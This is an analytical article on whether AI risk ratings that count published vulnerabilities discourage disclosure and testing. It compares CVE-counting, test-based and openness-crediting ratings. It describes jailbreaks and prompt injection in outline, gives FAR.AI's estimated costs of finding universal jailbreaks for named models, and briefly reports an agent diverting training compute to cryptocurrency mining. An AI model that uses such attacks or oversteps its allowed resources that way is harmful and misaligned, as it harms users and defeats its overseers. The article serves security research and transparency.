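# Do AI risk ratings that penalize disclosed vulnerabilities discourage transparency and research?

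## How does a flaw in an AI product become public?

An AI risk rating is a score or grade that buyers, insurers and regulators use to judge how risky an AI product is. Some ratings get worse when flaws in the product become public. A company can improve such a rating by building a safer product or by making sure that fewer flaws become public. This problem already existed for ordinary software, and it now affects chatbots, coding assistants and other products that run on AI models. How serious it is depends partly on how flaws become public and on how many of the steps the company controls.

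A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that someone could use to cause harm or gain unauthorised access. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme keeps the main public list of software vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds the programme, and the non-profit organisation MITRE runs it. Each vulnerability on the list has its own public identifier, also called a CVE. CVE-2025-59536, for example, identifies a flaw in Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may issue these identifiers, and many product makers, including OpenAI, are the CNAs for their own products. Infosecurity Magazine reported in April 2026 that the programme had 502 CNAs and about 327,000 records (*AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*).

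### One flaw, from discovery to advisory

Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer. When a user opens a project folder, a dialog appears for them to say whether they trust its contents. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that settings inside a project could make Claude Code run commands before the user had answered, so opening a stranger's project could give an attacker control of the computer. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) gives the dates of what followed.

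**Discovery.** Check Point's researchers were outsiders who studied the product on their own initiative. Companies also arrange searches. In red-teaming, people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, as when a company has testers try to make its chatbot leak customer records before launch. A bug bounty programme, such as OpenAI's, pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Outsiders may also want a safe harbour, a promise that they will not be punished for searching for or reporting flaws in good faith. A maker might promise, for example, not to sue a researcher who probes its product within published limits. At this stage, whoever found the flaw decides whether anyone else hears of it, unless that person works for the maker, in which case the maker decides.

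Check Point reported its findings to Anthropic privately on 3 September 2025 and published its own account on 25 February 2026. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Anthropic follows the same custom when its Claude models find flaws in open-source software. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, it notifies the project's maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before details become public. The custom does not settle whether the maker must ever disclose the flaw, and the CVE programme does not require any particular disclosure policy.

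**Triage.** The maker's security staff check that the flaw is real and judge how severe it is, usually on the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Claude Code flaw scored 8.7, or "high", in NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. An attacker could exploit it over a network without an account or special privileges, and could read, alter or disable whatever the program could reach, but the victim had to open the project first. The score measures the severity of this one flaw, not the overall safety of Claude Code. The maker can also reject a report during triage as harmless or out of scope, and outsiders can't see that decision while the report is private.

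Anthropic fixed the flaw on 22 September, nineteen days after the report. Most users didn't need to do anything, because Claude Code normally updates itself.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, assigned the flaw's CVE identifier. Anthropic was not yet a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organization that can assign these identifiers. It became one on 28 July 2026, as Callahan reported in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. The official record, CVE Program's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), shows that GitHub reserved the number on 17 September 2025, before the fix, and published the entry on 3 October. A reserved number comes with no public details of the flaw until the entry is published.

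An advisory is a maker's notice telling users what was wrong and which version to install. In its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), Anthropic thanked the finder and told users who update manually to install the latest version. Check Point published its full account nearly five months later. The account covers three flaws in Claude Code, and its timeline gives CVEs for two of them. For the other, which Anthropic fixed in August 2025, the timeline lists only a GitHub advisory, so a count of its CVEs would miss that flaw.

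### Who can force a record

The maker has considerable influence over this process, but only while the flaw is private. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the CNA whose scope best fits the product, often the maker, gets the first chance to issue an identifier. If it declines and the flaw is not yet public, the requester can only enter a dispute procedure. A CNA is not allowed to issue a CVE identifier for a flaw that nobody has published or expects to publish.

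Once a flaw is public, the maker has 72 hours to act. If it refuses or stays silent, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists, and if so must have another CNA issue the identifier within a further 72 hours. The finder's main leverage is therefore the ability to publish. In April 2026 the security company VulnCheck, itself a CNA, issued a CVE for another reported flaw in Claude Code and scored it 8.4. The entry in the US database, NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, is labelled "Disputed". Disputed records stay on the list, so a count that ignores the labels will include them.

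In July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, could read a file without leaving a trace in the audit log, the record an organisation keeps of who opened what. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in August. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, the researcher writes that Microsoft said it was not issuing a CVE because customers did not need to install anything and it had classed the flaw as "important" rather than "critical". Microsoft told the researcher on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers either, which is also reported in heise online's *AI assistant*.

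A silent fix is a repair that a company releases without a CVE or any public notice that a flaw existed. This one became known only because the researcher published. Microsoft's reasoning has some merit, since many customers treat a CVE as an instruction to update and here there was no update to make. But a hospital or bank with gaps in its log still had reason to know about the flaw. The CVE programme recommends, but does not require, disclosure when anyone besides the maker needs to assess the risk. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, did record the case. A rater who counts incidents could therefore have seen a flaw that a rater who counts CVEs would have missed.

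Whether a flaw becomes public depends heavily on where the product runs. Claude Code is a program that people install, so Anthropic had to tell at least some of them to update. Many AI products run entirely on the maker's servers, where the maker can change them overnight. CVE rules allow identifiers for such services, but OpenAI (2025) generally does not reserve them for server-side flaws. Its CVE policy also covers only flaws found outside its standard internal security processes.

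### Software defects and model behaviour

The Claude Code flaw was an ordinary defect in the program around the AI model, and programmers could find the faulty code, fix it, and state which versions had it. Copilot's logging fault was also in the product around the model.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user might present a dangerous request as fiction and get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Unlike an ordinary software flaw, a jailbreak has no faulty line of code to correct, because the behaviour comes from the model's training. The maker can train the model further or add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when it turns dangerous. These measures make jailbreaks rarer and harder but do not eliminate them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*,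 a commentary from July 2026, describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof does not establish how much skill and time an attacker needs to find a prompt that works, which can differ a lot between products.

Jailbreaks usually get no CVE. The CVE programme has no rule against AI flaws, and the organisations that assign CVEs may not accept or refuse a case solely because the product uses AI. As with any software, they must ask whether someone can exploit the weakness to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, or to break its security policy. Slipping past a detector, as many jailbreaks appear to do, does not normally qualify unless the maker explicitly claimed that the product would catch that pattern. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy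 and sends them to a separate channel. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that AI vendors' disclosure policies seldom accept jailbreaks.

Prompt injection flaws only sometimes receive a CVE. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. GitLab, a platform for software developers, had a flaw of this type that let an attacker extract the contents of a private discussion. Its CVE appears under GCVE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue entry for this class of weakness. GitLab issued another CVE of this type in October 2026, with a list of repaired versions, according to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026). Yet Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, gives seven ChatGPT flaws that might leak personal data as examples of the sort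 that typically receive no CVE. The harm sounds much the same, but one likely reason for the difference is that some GitLab customers run the software themselves and need a version number to upgrade to.

The CVE programme has been trying to clarify this line since August 2024, when it formed a working group on AI. A survey of the group's members on which AI flaws deserve a CVE gave "surprisingly mixed results", according to minutes from January 2025 (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook, and it told the CVE Board that most problems arise in the applications built around models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). According to Keller, the group's early position was that a prompt injection that merely evades detection should generally get no CVE, while one that exposes personal data can get one. In 2026 the programme also worked on a separate issue,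 the large number of flaws that AI tools now find in other people's software. It held a public forum in July, and its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for AI companies that want to issue CVEs for such flaws. Neither effort extends CVEs to jailbreaks, and in practice individual CNAs still decide whether a doubtful AI flaw gets a CVE.

### The worry, and three questions

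In April 2023, CISA and agencies from six other countries urged software makers to publish complete records of the flaws in their products. Their guidance, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), advised readers to "beware of the temptation to count CVEs as a negative metric", because a high number can also be a sign of healthy testing.

Suppose two companies sell AI assistants that are equally flawed. One pays outsiders to attack its product and publishes the forty flaws they find in a year. Its rival bans outside testing, fixes the flaws it notices, and publishes four. A count-based rating, which worsens as more published flaws or incidents are recorded against a product or its maker, ranks the rival higher. Buyers who trust the rating choose the product that fewer people have examined. Managers at the open company see that the reports it is paying for are losing it customers,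 so they cut back on testing. Across the market, fewer flaws are published and ratings improve, but attackers find as many flaws as before. The problem is worse for jailbreaks, because an outsider who publishes one usually cannot get a CVE for it, and a maker that discloses one cannot offer a complete fix.

This is the strongest form of the worry, but so far it is only an argument about incentives. Companies also have reasons to look for flaws and admit them: attackers may find them first, customers may demand advisories, and a concealed flaw that surfaces later can do more damage than an early notice. Evidence is needed to show which incentives are stronger, and three questions have to be answered separately because fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, a law requiring companies to publish every flaw they knew of would end silent fixes, but if each publication still lowered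 their ratings, it would also give them a reason to search less for flaws.

- **Does a penalty reduce the publication of known flaws?** A company that already knows of a flaw can rule the report out of scope, fix the fault silently, or decline to issue a CVE. Such choices sometimes leave traces, as in the Copilot case, where a frustrated finder went public.
- **Does a penalty reduce search effort?** Search effort is the time, money and outside access that go into looking for flaws in a product. A company can shrink its red team or close its bug bounty without concealing anything, since it never learns what it would have found. This makes the effect hard to detect from outside.
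- **Does a penalty reduce outsiders' access?** Access is part of search effort, but companies control it by different means, such as terms of use, account bans and the limits of a safe harbour. It also has a consequence of its own, because independent researchers are the people most able to publish a flaw when the maker would rather not.

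## Which ratings count published flaws, and which run their own tests?

All three questions assume that a rating penalizes disclosure, which is true of count-based ratings but not of every rating. In a test-based rating, the rater attacks the product and scores the result, regardless of what the maker has published. Openness-crediting ratings give a company points for practices such as running a bug bounty or reporting incidents. Several ratings mix these approaches, so the only way to find out how a disclosure affects a score is to check the rating's inputs and calculations.

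### An insurer that counts CVEs

Coalition, which sells cyber insurance in the United States and other countries, launched its Risky Tech Ranking in April 2025. The ranking covers technology vendors in general and now includes some that make AI products. Coalition writes in *Why We Built This* that it kept finding products that did not adequately protect the businesses using them, including businesses it might insure, and that it wanted to help buyers choose more carefully.

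Coalition's *Methodology* sets out the calculation. Coalition takes every vulnerability in the US National Vulnerability Database, matches each one to a vendor, and weights it by how likely attackers are to exploit it. The weights come from the company's own Coalition Exploit Scoring System (ESS). Adding up the weights for one vendor over a given period produces its score, and a higher score means a riskier vendor. The sum is equivalent to:

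Vendor Score = number of vulnerabilities × average ESS score

In Coalition's example, a vendor has three vulnerabilities in a year, with ESS scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to a Vendor Score of 1. If the vendor's engineers then found a minor fourth flaw with an ESS score of 0.1, fixed it and published a CVE, the Vendor Score would rise to 1.1. Customers would be safer and the average flaw would be less dangerous (0.275, down from 0.33), but the score would be 10% worse. If the engineers had fixed the flaw without publishing a CVE, the score would have stayed at 1.

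ESS scores are never negative, so publishing another flaw can't improve the total. The formula also gives no credit for search effort, bug bounties or quick repairs. If the two equally flawed AI assistants in the previous section have the same average ESS score, the one with forty published flaws gets a total ten times as bad as the one with four.

The exploitability weight softens the penalty, so a vendor with many harmless flaws can rank as less risky than one with a few dangerous ones. AI vendors first reached the top 30 in Coalition's *Risky Tech Ranking* (2026) for the first quarter, which included n8n, the maker of a workflow automation tool, and OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. n8n ranked 16th and OpenClaw 23rd, even though n8n had 50 CVEs and OpenClaw had 234. n8n's average ESS score must therefore have been more than four and a half times OpenClaw's.

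A large enough count still outweighs the average. In Coalition's *Risky Tech Ranking* (2026) for the second quarter, OpenClaw's count had jumped to 539 and it had overtaken n8n, which had 88. In the same update, the software company Oracle passed the network equipment maker Cisco. Oracle's count rose from 331 to 633 while its average ESS score fell, and Cisco's count dropped from 357 to 311 while its average rose. Dividing the published scores by the counts gives about 0.06 per flaw for Oracle (40.62 over 633) and 0.11 for Cisco (32.7 over 311). Oracle's average flaw was therefore less likely to attract an attack, but Oracle climbed to 5th on the list of risky vendors and Cisco slipped to 7th. Coalition also noted that Oracle's July patch release addressed another 1,434 CVEs across 334 products. A vendor that fixes and publishes that many flaws will tend to rank badly under this formula.

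One disclosure hurts a small vendor's score proportionally more than a large vendor's. A flaw with Oracle's average weight raises Oracle's score by less than 0.2%. The same flaw would raise the score of a vendor at the overall average, 0.208 in the second quarter, by nearly a third. A small AI company's score would rise a lot when it published its first few CVEs, but the company would probably remain far from the top of the list, which gets most of the publicity.

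Coalition justifies relying on the government database by saying that most mainstream vendors are CNAs and are "solely responsible" for issuing vulnerabilities in their products, so they can easily check and challenge the data. This makes the data fairer to vendors in one respect, but it also means that the companies being scored write much of the input. "Solely" is slightly too strong, given VulnCheck's CVE for Claude Code, but it is accurate for flaws that only the maker knows about.

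A vendor can improve its score by writing safer software, which is what Coalition wants, but also by publishing fewer flaws, looking for fewer, or disputing a vulnerability record. The score depends too on the names a company does business under, because Coalition scores the vendor names in a government dictionary, not the legal owners. Facebook and WhatsApp count as two vendors although Meta owns both, while Chrome and Android both count toward Google's score.

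### What RiskRubric's Reputation grade measured

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, introduced RiskRubric in 2025 to rate AI models. It gives each model a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) described testing each model with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 hostile ones, and reviewing its documentation. The results went into six categories, weighted 25% for security, 20% each for reliability and privacy, 15% each for transparency and safety, and 5% for reputation.

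Reputation is the pillar that might have penalized published flaws. Sima's only description of it is that CSA would track "a model's history and improvement over time". That is not a count of CVEs, and since it included improvement, a maker with a bad start could presumably recover. But Reavis (2025) explained in *RiskRubric* that CSA collected evidence from public sources as well as from its own attacks, so a widely reported flaw could have affected the score. Even then, if the total is a plain weighted average, dropping from a perfect Reputation score to zero would lower it by only five points out of a hundred.

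Losing five points can still matter if it puts a model below a cut-off. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quoted a marketing executive at another security firm who suggested that buyers refuse any model below a B on security and privacy. Reputation wouldn't affect a cut-off on those two pillars, but it would count if a buyer set the cut-off on the overall grade.

In June 2026 CSA announced a revision that removed its Reputation pillar because, according to Catteddu's *RiskRubric Updates* (2026), it mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. Its replacement, Excessive Agency, tests whether a system stays within the limits of its task. Security now has a weight of 20% and the other five pillars 16% each. CSA also extended the scheme from models to AI agents and to MCP servers, the connectors through which models reach outside tools and data. Cloud Security Alliance's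 *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes scores calculated from the impact, likelihood and success rate of attacks, so the revised version is a test-based rating.

In the first version, the Transparency pillar covered published data sources, training and licence terms, so a maker could have scored well on it without publishing a vulnerability.

The revision also changes who does the testing. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) previously used one testing engine, but under the new scheme several organisations run their own, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. CSA's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) presents this as a way to make ratings more trustworthy. A new confidence index depends on how many separate engines contributed to a score, so a buyer can see whether a good grade came from one tester or three. Coalition's ranking has nothing comparable. CSA's index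 doesn't measure how much effort the maker puts into finding its own flaws, so a company that closed its bug bounty would have the same confidence index as before.

CSA promised the new shared platform for the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it has opened. SecurityBrief reported that Tumeryk had launched a beta of its scoring service for the revised scheme, and that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper.

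### Ratings built on the rater's own attacks

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, bases its ratings on its own tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI attacked four leading models in July under identical conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts that its toolkit assembled automatically. The researchers were looking for what they call a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area such as biology or cyberattacks. The score is their estimate of how much money an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one.

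In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak, one that worked in every area tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5. Finding one that worked only for cyberattacks cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These costs are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and it says that withstanding the test does not certify a model as secure.

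This calculation leaves out disclosures, so the $58 price does not directly depend on how many reports xAI, which makes Grok, has published about its own model's weaknesses. The reliable way to raise the price is to improve the safeguards.

F5, a security and networking company, publishes a similar rating called the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which it acquired with the start-up CalypsoAI. A higher score means a more secure model. The score reflects how much harm each attack would do and how hard it was to carry out, including the least computing power that a successful attack needs. By contrast, many researchers report only the share of their attacks that succeed, which treats trivial and catastrophic failures alike. F5's description gives no numerical weights, so a model maker can't work out in advance how many points a given repair would add. A companion score, from 0 to 100,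 measures how well a whole AI system resists automated attackers that learn as they go. F5 sells the red-teaming product that produces this companion score, so it has a commercial reason to find the problem serious. Coalition's ranking also includes F5, which rose from 61st to 20th riskiest vendor in the second quarter of 2026.

The security company Snyk publishes a third rating of this type, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 where lower is better. *How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026) describes testing each model in several roles, including coding agent and personal assistant, against an automated attacker with a fixed budget. In August 2026, its example OpenAI models ranged from 83 for GPT 5.6 Terra to 316 for GPT-OSS 120B. A stronger attacker or a larger budget could raise the measured success rates, so the scores are better for comparing models under the same attack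 than for measuring absolute danger.

Hofer and colleagues also explain why raters of AI models would want to run their own tests rather than count published flaws. In ordinary code, a particular vulnerability either exists or it doesn't, so a list of known ones makes sense. A model can respond to an effectively unlimited range of inputs, and its responses vary, so nobody can show that it will never produce a certain output. But a rater can measure how much effort it takes to elicit that output. Jailbreaks also seldom get a CVE, so anyone who ranked models by counting CVEs would have very little to count.

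Test-based ratings also have weaknesses. FAR.AI's test would not have caught the Claude Code and Copilot flaws, which were in software outside the model. RiskRubric's extension to agents and MCP servers covers some of that software. Makers can also tune a model to do well on a known test without making it much safer, a risk that ReversingLabs' interviewees raised about RiskRubric.

Disclosure can still affect a test-based score indirectly. F5 adds more than 10,000 attack prompts to its library every month, and some of the jailbreaks that worked for FAR.AI used components from public forums and code repositories. If a company publishes a weakness it hasn't fixed, testers may start using it and the score may fall, but publishing a weakness after fixing it shouldn't lower the score. This gives companies a much better incentive than Coalition does, since Coalition counts the CVE against the vendor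 even after the repair. The incentive is weaker for jailbreaks, because developers can seldom fix those completely.

Ratings based on a rater's own tests may discourage openness in another way. The rater needs access to the product, and a maker that dislikes the results may have ways to restrict that access. This shifts the pressure from the publication of flaws to outsiders' access.

### Credit for openness

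The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies, not products. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine AI developers and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the areas they know. Indicators have no fixed weights within an area, so each expert decides which matter most. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades.

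One of the six Risk Assessment indicators is whether a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its models' behaviour, including jailbreaks. Search effort therefore counts in a company's favour, whereas in Coalition's formula it counts against the company. The experts see how much each programme pays, what it covers and what participants may say about it. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one in a programme on biological risks, but both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. An expert may mark them down for that, but a company can still get much of the credit for paying people to look for flaws even if it keeps their findings private.

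The institute credits publication in a separate category, Information Sharing, where one of ten indicators covers whether companies report serious incidents to governments, to one another or to the public. The institute lists published reports on recent incidents and openness about warning signs during development as good practice.

The summer edition then added an indicator that can count a company's disclosures against it. Major Safety Incidents & Response, one of nine indicators under Current Harms, records publicly reported incidents in which a company's products caused serious harm or could have done so. Some entries come from lawsuits and outside researchers, and others from the companies' own disclosures. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. The edition lists this incident under Current Harms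 and also among the disclosures that count towards Information Sharing. Alibaba Cloud has an entry for an agent that diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining during training, which Alibaba's own researchers described in a paper.

If every expert weighted the indicators equally, the bug bounty indicator would be worth one sixth of one sixth of the overall grade, or 2.8%. The incident record would be worth 1.9% and incident reporting 1.7%, so the most a company could gain by reporting an incident would nearly equal the most it could lose. The incident record isn't purely a count of harms, because experts also consider whether the company disclosed the incident openly and what it did afterwards. The real effect can't be calculated because the experts' actual weights and individual grades are confidential.

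Anthropic's result is slightly reassuring. Despite the espionage entry, the company received the highest grades of the nine, a B- for Current Harms and a C+ overall. A company can therefore report its own incident and still rank first in this index. Those grades also reflect other evidence, such as benchmark results, so the disclosure may still have lowered them. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor safety when a company says little, a problem for anyone who relies on public evidence.

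### What supplier-risk scores deduct for

Large companies also use supplier-risk ratings to check the firms they buy from, including AI companies. These ratings often mention CVEs, which makes them seem more similar to Coalition's ranking than they are.

SecurityScorecard rates more than a million organisations by examining their systems from the internet. Insurers can use the scores to set premiums, and lenders can use them in credit decisions, according to Sohval (2024), *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology*. The company deducts points when an organisation runs software with known, unpatched vulnerabilities. Mastercard's *Glossary* for its RiskRecon service likewise ties CVEs to outdated software on a company's machines. An AI company therefore doesn't directly lose points on this measure for publishing a flaw in its own product, but its customers could if they run the product on servers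 visible from the internet and are slow to install the update. The AI company could lose some goodwill as a result, though publication also tells customers to update.

For incidents, SecurityScorecard penalizes companies more for being attacked than for being honest. Alleged breaches and ransomware attacks, both filed under "Hacker Chatter", can lower a company's score even if it hasn't admitted anything. SecurityScorecard also applies a separate breach penalty.

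ProcessUnity bases 80% of its risk index on information that suppliers provide and attest to themselves, with supporting documents. Outside data, including vulnerabilities and past breaches, makes up at most the other 20%, so a supplier's candor on a questionnaire matters more here than its CVE record.

Rankiteo's *Top 100 Worst Software Development Companies* (2026) comes closer to a pure count. It scores software firms with at least 3,000 employees from 100 to 1,000, and the lowest-scoring firms have the heaviest accumulated record of cyber incidents. A firm that reports a breach can expect to lose points but will recover some of them over time, because older incidents count for less. The score also reflects the firm's industry and market value.

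### How the ratings compare

| Rating | Main input | Type | Direct effect of publishing a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's Risky Tech Ranking | CVEs, weighted by likelihood of attack | Count-based | Score gets worse with every CVE |
| Rankiteo's score | Cyber incidents, with older ones counting less | Count-based, for incidents | Little for a flaw alone; an incident lowers the score |
| RiskRubric, first version | CSA's own tests, public information, 5% for reputation | Mostly test-based | Small at most |
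| RiskRubric, 2026 revision | Attacks by several testers | Test-based | None |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Test-based | None |
| F5's CASI | Attacks, weighted by harm and difficulty | Test-based | None |
| Snyk's model risk score | Success rate of an automated attacker | Test-based | None |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Expert judgement of practices, benchmarks and incidents | Openness-crediting, with an incident record | Mixed: credit for reporting, possible loss for the incident |
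| SecurityScorecard | Weaknesses in the systems a company runs, plus breaches | Mixed: the rater's own scans, plus incidents | None for the maker; slow customers may lose points |
| ProcessUnity's risk index | Mostly the supplier's own attested answers | Mixed | Small at most |

Ratings designed for AI models usually run their own tests, and none of those in the table subtracts points for each CVE. This comparison doesn't account for how many buyers rely on each rating. AI companies face CVE counting mainly through the software they build around models, especially software that customers install, as n8n and OpenClaw have. One company can easily face both kinds of rating. A CVE in Claude Code is the sort of record that Coalition counts, while FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks Anthropic's models by how well they withstand attacks.

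## What does a count of published flaws measure?

A rater can count a flaw only if it exists, someone finds it and someone publishes it. For one product over a given period, the count is therefore:

Published flaws = flaws present × share found × share of those published

Only the first factor describes how well the maker built the product. The share found depends on search effort, by the maker and by outsiders, and the share published depends largely on the maker's disclosure habits. Buyers would rather know how many flaws are still in the product. If the maker fixes every flaw that anyone finds, that number is:

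Remaining flaws = flaws present × (1 − share found)

Finding more flaws in a product raises the count and lowers the number that remain. If nothing else about the product changes, a higher count therefore indicates a safer product.

Suppose maker A's product has 100 flaws. A finds and fixes 60 of them and publishes 54 of those. Maker B's product has 200 flaws. B finds and fixes 20 of them and publishes 10 of those.

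| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws present at the start | 100 | 200 |
| Found and fixed | 60 | 20 |
| Published | 54 | 10 |
| Remaining | 40 | 180 |

A count of published flaws ranks B as much safer than A, although the product B's customers use has four and a half times as many unfixed flaws as A's. Weighting each flaw by its likelihood of attack, as Coalition does, would correctly rank A as safer only if B's published flaws were on average more than 5.4 times as likely to be attacked as A's.

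A rater can't work out from the count how many flaws remain. A count of 54 also fits a product with 1,080 flaws whose maker finds 10% and publishes half of those, which leaves 972 flaws in place. To tell that product from A's, a rater would need to know the share of flaws found, and even the maker doesn't know that, because it doesn't know how many it has missed.

Real products are more complicated than this example. Some flaws are far more dangerous than others, and programmers add new ones while fixing old ones. The three factors are also probably correlated. A company that takes security seriously is likely to write fewer flaws, which lowers its count, but also to look harder for them and publish more of what it finds, which raises it.

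### Two browsers in 2026

In 2026, the makers of two web browsers used AI models to greatly increase their search for flaws within a few months. The share of flaws they found changed much faster than the browsers did, so their counts show how that share affects a published total.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in 2025, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison transcribed. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mozilla fixed far more security bugs in April than the 258 it fixed in all of 2025.

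Most of the increase came from searching the code with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 of the 423 fixes to this search. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 through further AI searches and older methods. The count rose because people found more bugs, not because Firefox's programmers had suddenly started to write worse code. One of the bugs was 15 years old and another was 20, so both were already in the product in the months when the count was about 20.

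Mozilla rated most of the new flaws, 180 of 271, as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It adds that one such bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, because an attacker has to combine several to get past its layers of protection.

Chrome's numbers rose too. VulnCheck counted 194 Chrome CVEs in all of 2025 and 378 by mid-May 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). Google's own counts, which track security fixes per release, are higher. Chrome 149 and 150 together contained 1,072 fixes, more than the previous 23 major versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). By the end of July, the total for the year had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

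Google says it discloses every security bug that reaches the main version of Chrome, whoever found it. Since Coalition counts Chrome's CVEs toward Google's score, this year's fixes will have made Google look riskier to anyone who relies on that ranking. Google says that finding and fixing more bugs "is not a sign of failure". It has an interest in saying so, but the count supports its point here, because it rises when Google fixes and discloses more bugs.

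It is harder to say how much safer the browsers have become. Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for August reports 327 security fixes in Chrome 152, and the October *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) reports 353 in Chrome 156, released eight weeks later. The supply of flaws had not visibly shrunk. If the counts fell while the search stayed just as intense, that would be good evidence that few easily found flaws were left.

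A maker may control little of the search for flaws in its product. The October release note credits one critical flaw to an Anthropic researcher assisted by Claude and another to OpenAI's Codex Security. A product's count can therefore rise because other companies decided to examine it, and popular products get more of that attention.

### An uneven surge

Vendors' counts of published flaws have not risen together, as they would have if every vendor had increased its search effort by the same amount. In that case, a ranking might still have been valid. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examined the 100 CNAs that publish the most CVEs and found that only 24 had measurably sped up their publishing in the previous 18 months, while others held steady or slowed down. Growth in the total had already picked up in October 2022, before AI could have had much to do with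 it.

Empirical Security, which studies vulnerability data, explains the gap between the reports of AI discoveries and the CVE figures by noting that people at the CNAs still have to triage each report and may not have time for all of them. The analysis doesn't establish which of the 24 sped up because of AI, and it may already understate the change. Monthly disclosures across all products rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in Greig (2026).

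When a vendor has a backlog of vulnerability reports, its count of published flaws for one quarter partly measures how quickly its staff worked through them. At the CVE Program's forum on 30 July, some participants said their incoming reports had grown tenfold or more, with many duplicates and false alarms, and several described backlogs and delays in issuing CVEs (CVE Program, 2026). These were volunteered comments, not a representative survey, and a minority of participants had noticed no meaningful change.

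Differences between vendors' 2026 counts therefore partly reflect how early each vendor started using AI to search for flaws. A vendor that hasn't started may have a low count only because its flaws haven't been found yet.

### What counts as one flaw?

The formula at the start of this section assumes that each published flaw adds one to the count, but CVE practice varies. Mozilla fixed 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 and published them under three CVEs, one of which covered 154 bugs, with the individual bugs listed underneath. Mozilla notes that some other browser makers create no CVEs for flaws they find themselves. OpenAI's policy has a similar effect because it leaves out flaws found in its standard internal security processes.

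Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally, in anticipation of a possible change to the CVE rules, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). Memory-safety bugs let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, had 167 CVEs, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Those CVEs probably cover only about half as many flaws as the three CVEs did in April. A rater who adds up CVEs would see a steep deterioration, mostly because Mozilla changed how it reports bugs.

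Braun and Kerschbaumer, who work on Firefox's security, conclude that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because vendors don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover internally. Vendors can use that freedom to hide flaws, but the Firefox case shows that the counts diverge even when nobody is hiding anything.

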